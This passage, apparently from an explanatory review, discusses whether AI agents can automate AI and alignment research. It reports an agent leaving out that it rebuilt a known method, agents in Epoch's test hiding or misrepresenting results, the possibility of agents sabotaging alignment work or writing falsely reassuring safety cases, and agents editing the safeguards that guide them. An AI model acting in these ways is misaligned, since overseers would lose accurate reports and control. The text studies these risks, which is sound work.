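Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, but did not mention this in its account. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments gave negative results. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was also difficult. This is a single task, and agents do better when they can optimise a clear score. In Prime Intellect's 2026 contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, no agent found a fundamentally new method either, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than the other models at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results.

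In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on questions that have no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to work on each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, but they discarded reasonable hypotheses after small, weak tests. Automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

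The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same failings. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, unlike the agents in Epoch's test. One possible reason is that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number. If so, a laboratory that rewards its research agents for higher scores should expect more overstatement than one that asks them open questions, though two small studies can't establish this.

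### Is alignment research more exposed?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) examines how a plan to hand this work to AI could fail. People might be unable to tell good research from bad, the agents might deliberately sabotage it, or there might not be enough time and resources. The first problem is the one that matters for honest agents, and it is greatest for conceptual questions. For example, nobody can test in advance whether a model that behaves well under supervision will still do so when it is much more capable than its supervisors.

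In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues criticise a plan in which agents write the safety case (the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough) for each new generation of agents, and take over the research once they outperform people at every relevant task. They argue that because many of these tasks lack clear criteria for success, the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

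A safety case can look much stronger than it is when the studies it cites share a flaw. Suppose it cites ten studies, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in the model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but could be close to 10% if they all use the same faulty honesty test. An agent writing the safety case might treat the ten papers as independent and report a figure near one in ten billion.

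Research on AI's capabilities has the same problem to a lesser degree. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by measures such as revenue, while judgements of alignment depend on people who may be wrong. Developers can also usually try again after a failed capabilities project, but they might not get another chance if they deployed a dangerous model because of a false safety result.

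The main reply is that much alignment work is empirical. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* notes that many alignment tasks resemble ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as writing complex code and obtaining good data. Carlsmith also favours automating the empirical work first, and thinks agents able to do it well could then help with the conceptual work.

Research on weak-to-strong supervision illustrates how this could work. Researchers want to know how people could train models that are more capable than they are, so they have a weak model supervise a stronger one. Because they keep the true answers, they can measure how much of the strong model's ability the weak supervision brings out:

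$$\frac{\text{score with weak supervision}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{score with true answers}-\text{weak model's score}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on true answers and 81% when trained on the weak model's answers, then training on the weak model's answers achieves 21 of the possible 30 points of improvement over the weak model, or 70%. An agent can try many training methods and score each one this way. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues in which agents working in parallel did this and outperformed a limited human baseline. This is direct evidence that agents can make progress on a recognised alignment problem.

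Laboratories' own reports from 2026 are also encouraging, though most concern AI development in general. OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 throughout their work, from debugging training systems to running experiments, and Anthropic reported that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, according to The Decoder. But when Anthropic followed up several early claims that its Claude Mythos Preview model had independently made a major research contribution, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

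Both sides could accept all of this evidence. They disagree mainly about whether methods that work on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them. A weak model's mistakes may not resemble those people make when supervising a far more capable system. Agents may also be poor at judging which projects would help settle this question. Chen and colleagues built the SoundnessBench benchmark from 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had rated for soundness, and all twelve models they tested tended to be too optimistic about the proposals. An agent that approved too many weak alignment proposals would waste resources, but approving too many weak safety arguments could do much more damage.

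### Noticing that the score has become misleading

An agent can sometimes discover that its own evaluator has stopped working. Shi and colleagues' Amazon training system did this when its internal score kept rising but its competition score did not. Chen and colleagues consider this the first practical sign that a self-improving system can correct the signal that guides it.

People had prepared the system to notice the problem. After each round, one agent had to complete a report with five fixed sections, including a comparison of the internal and competition scores. A set of rules that the agents could read but not edit made the competition score authoritative and required them to watch the gap between the two. In each round, one of the eight agents ran the unmodified method to show how much scores varied by chance. The system could not change the starting code or the evaluation software,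 but it could revise its search policy, including how large a gain was needed to adopt a change. The system itself worked out how to respond to the problem, for example by reducing the share of overrepresented puzzle types in the training data. That is an achievement, but it is easier than discovering without help that a trusted score is wrong.

The read-only rules were important because an agent that could rewrite them could have made the internal score authoritative again. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that an agent with enough access to its own software can reach any safeguard in that software, so designers should keep safeguards outside it.

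A second score can reveal an error in the first only if it doesn't have the same error. The competition score measured accuracy on puzzles, so it would not have shown that the model was becoming less honest. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem, frame lock-in, in which a system has accurate feedback and makes steady progress towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. A second score for the same goal would not reveal this problem, because it would agree with the first.

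Outside evaluators can provide another measurement, but the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated the model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, but did not regard any of its figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An error in OpenAI's scores could therefore have affected METR's conclusion too.
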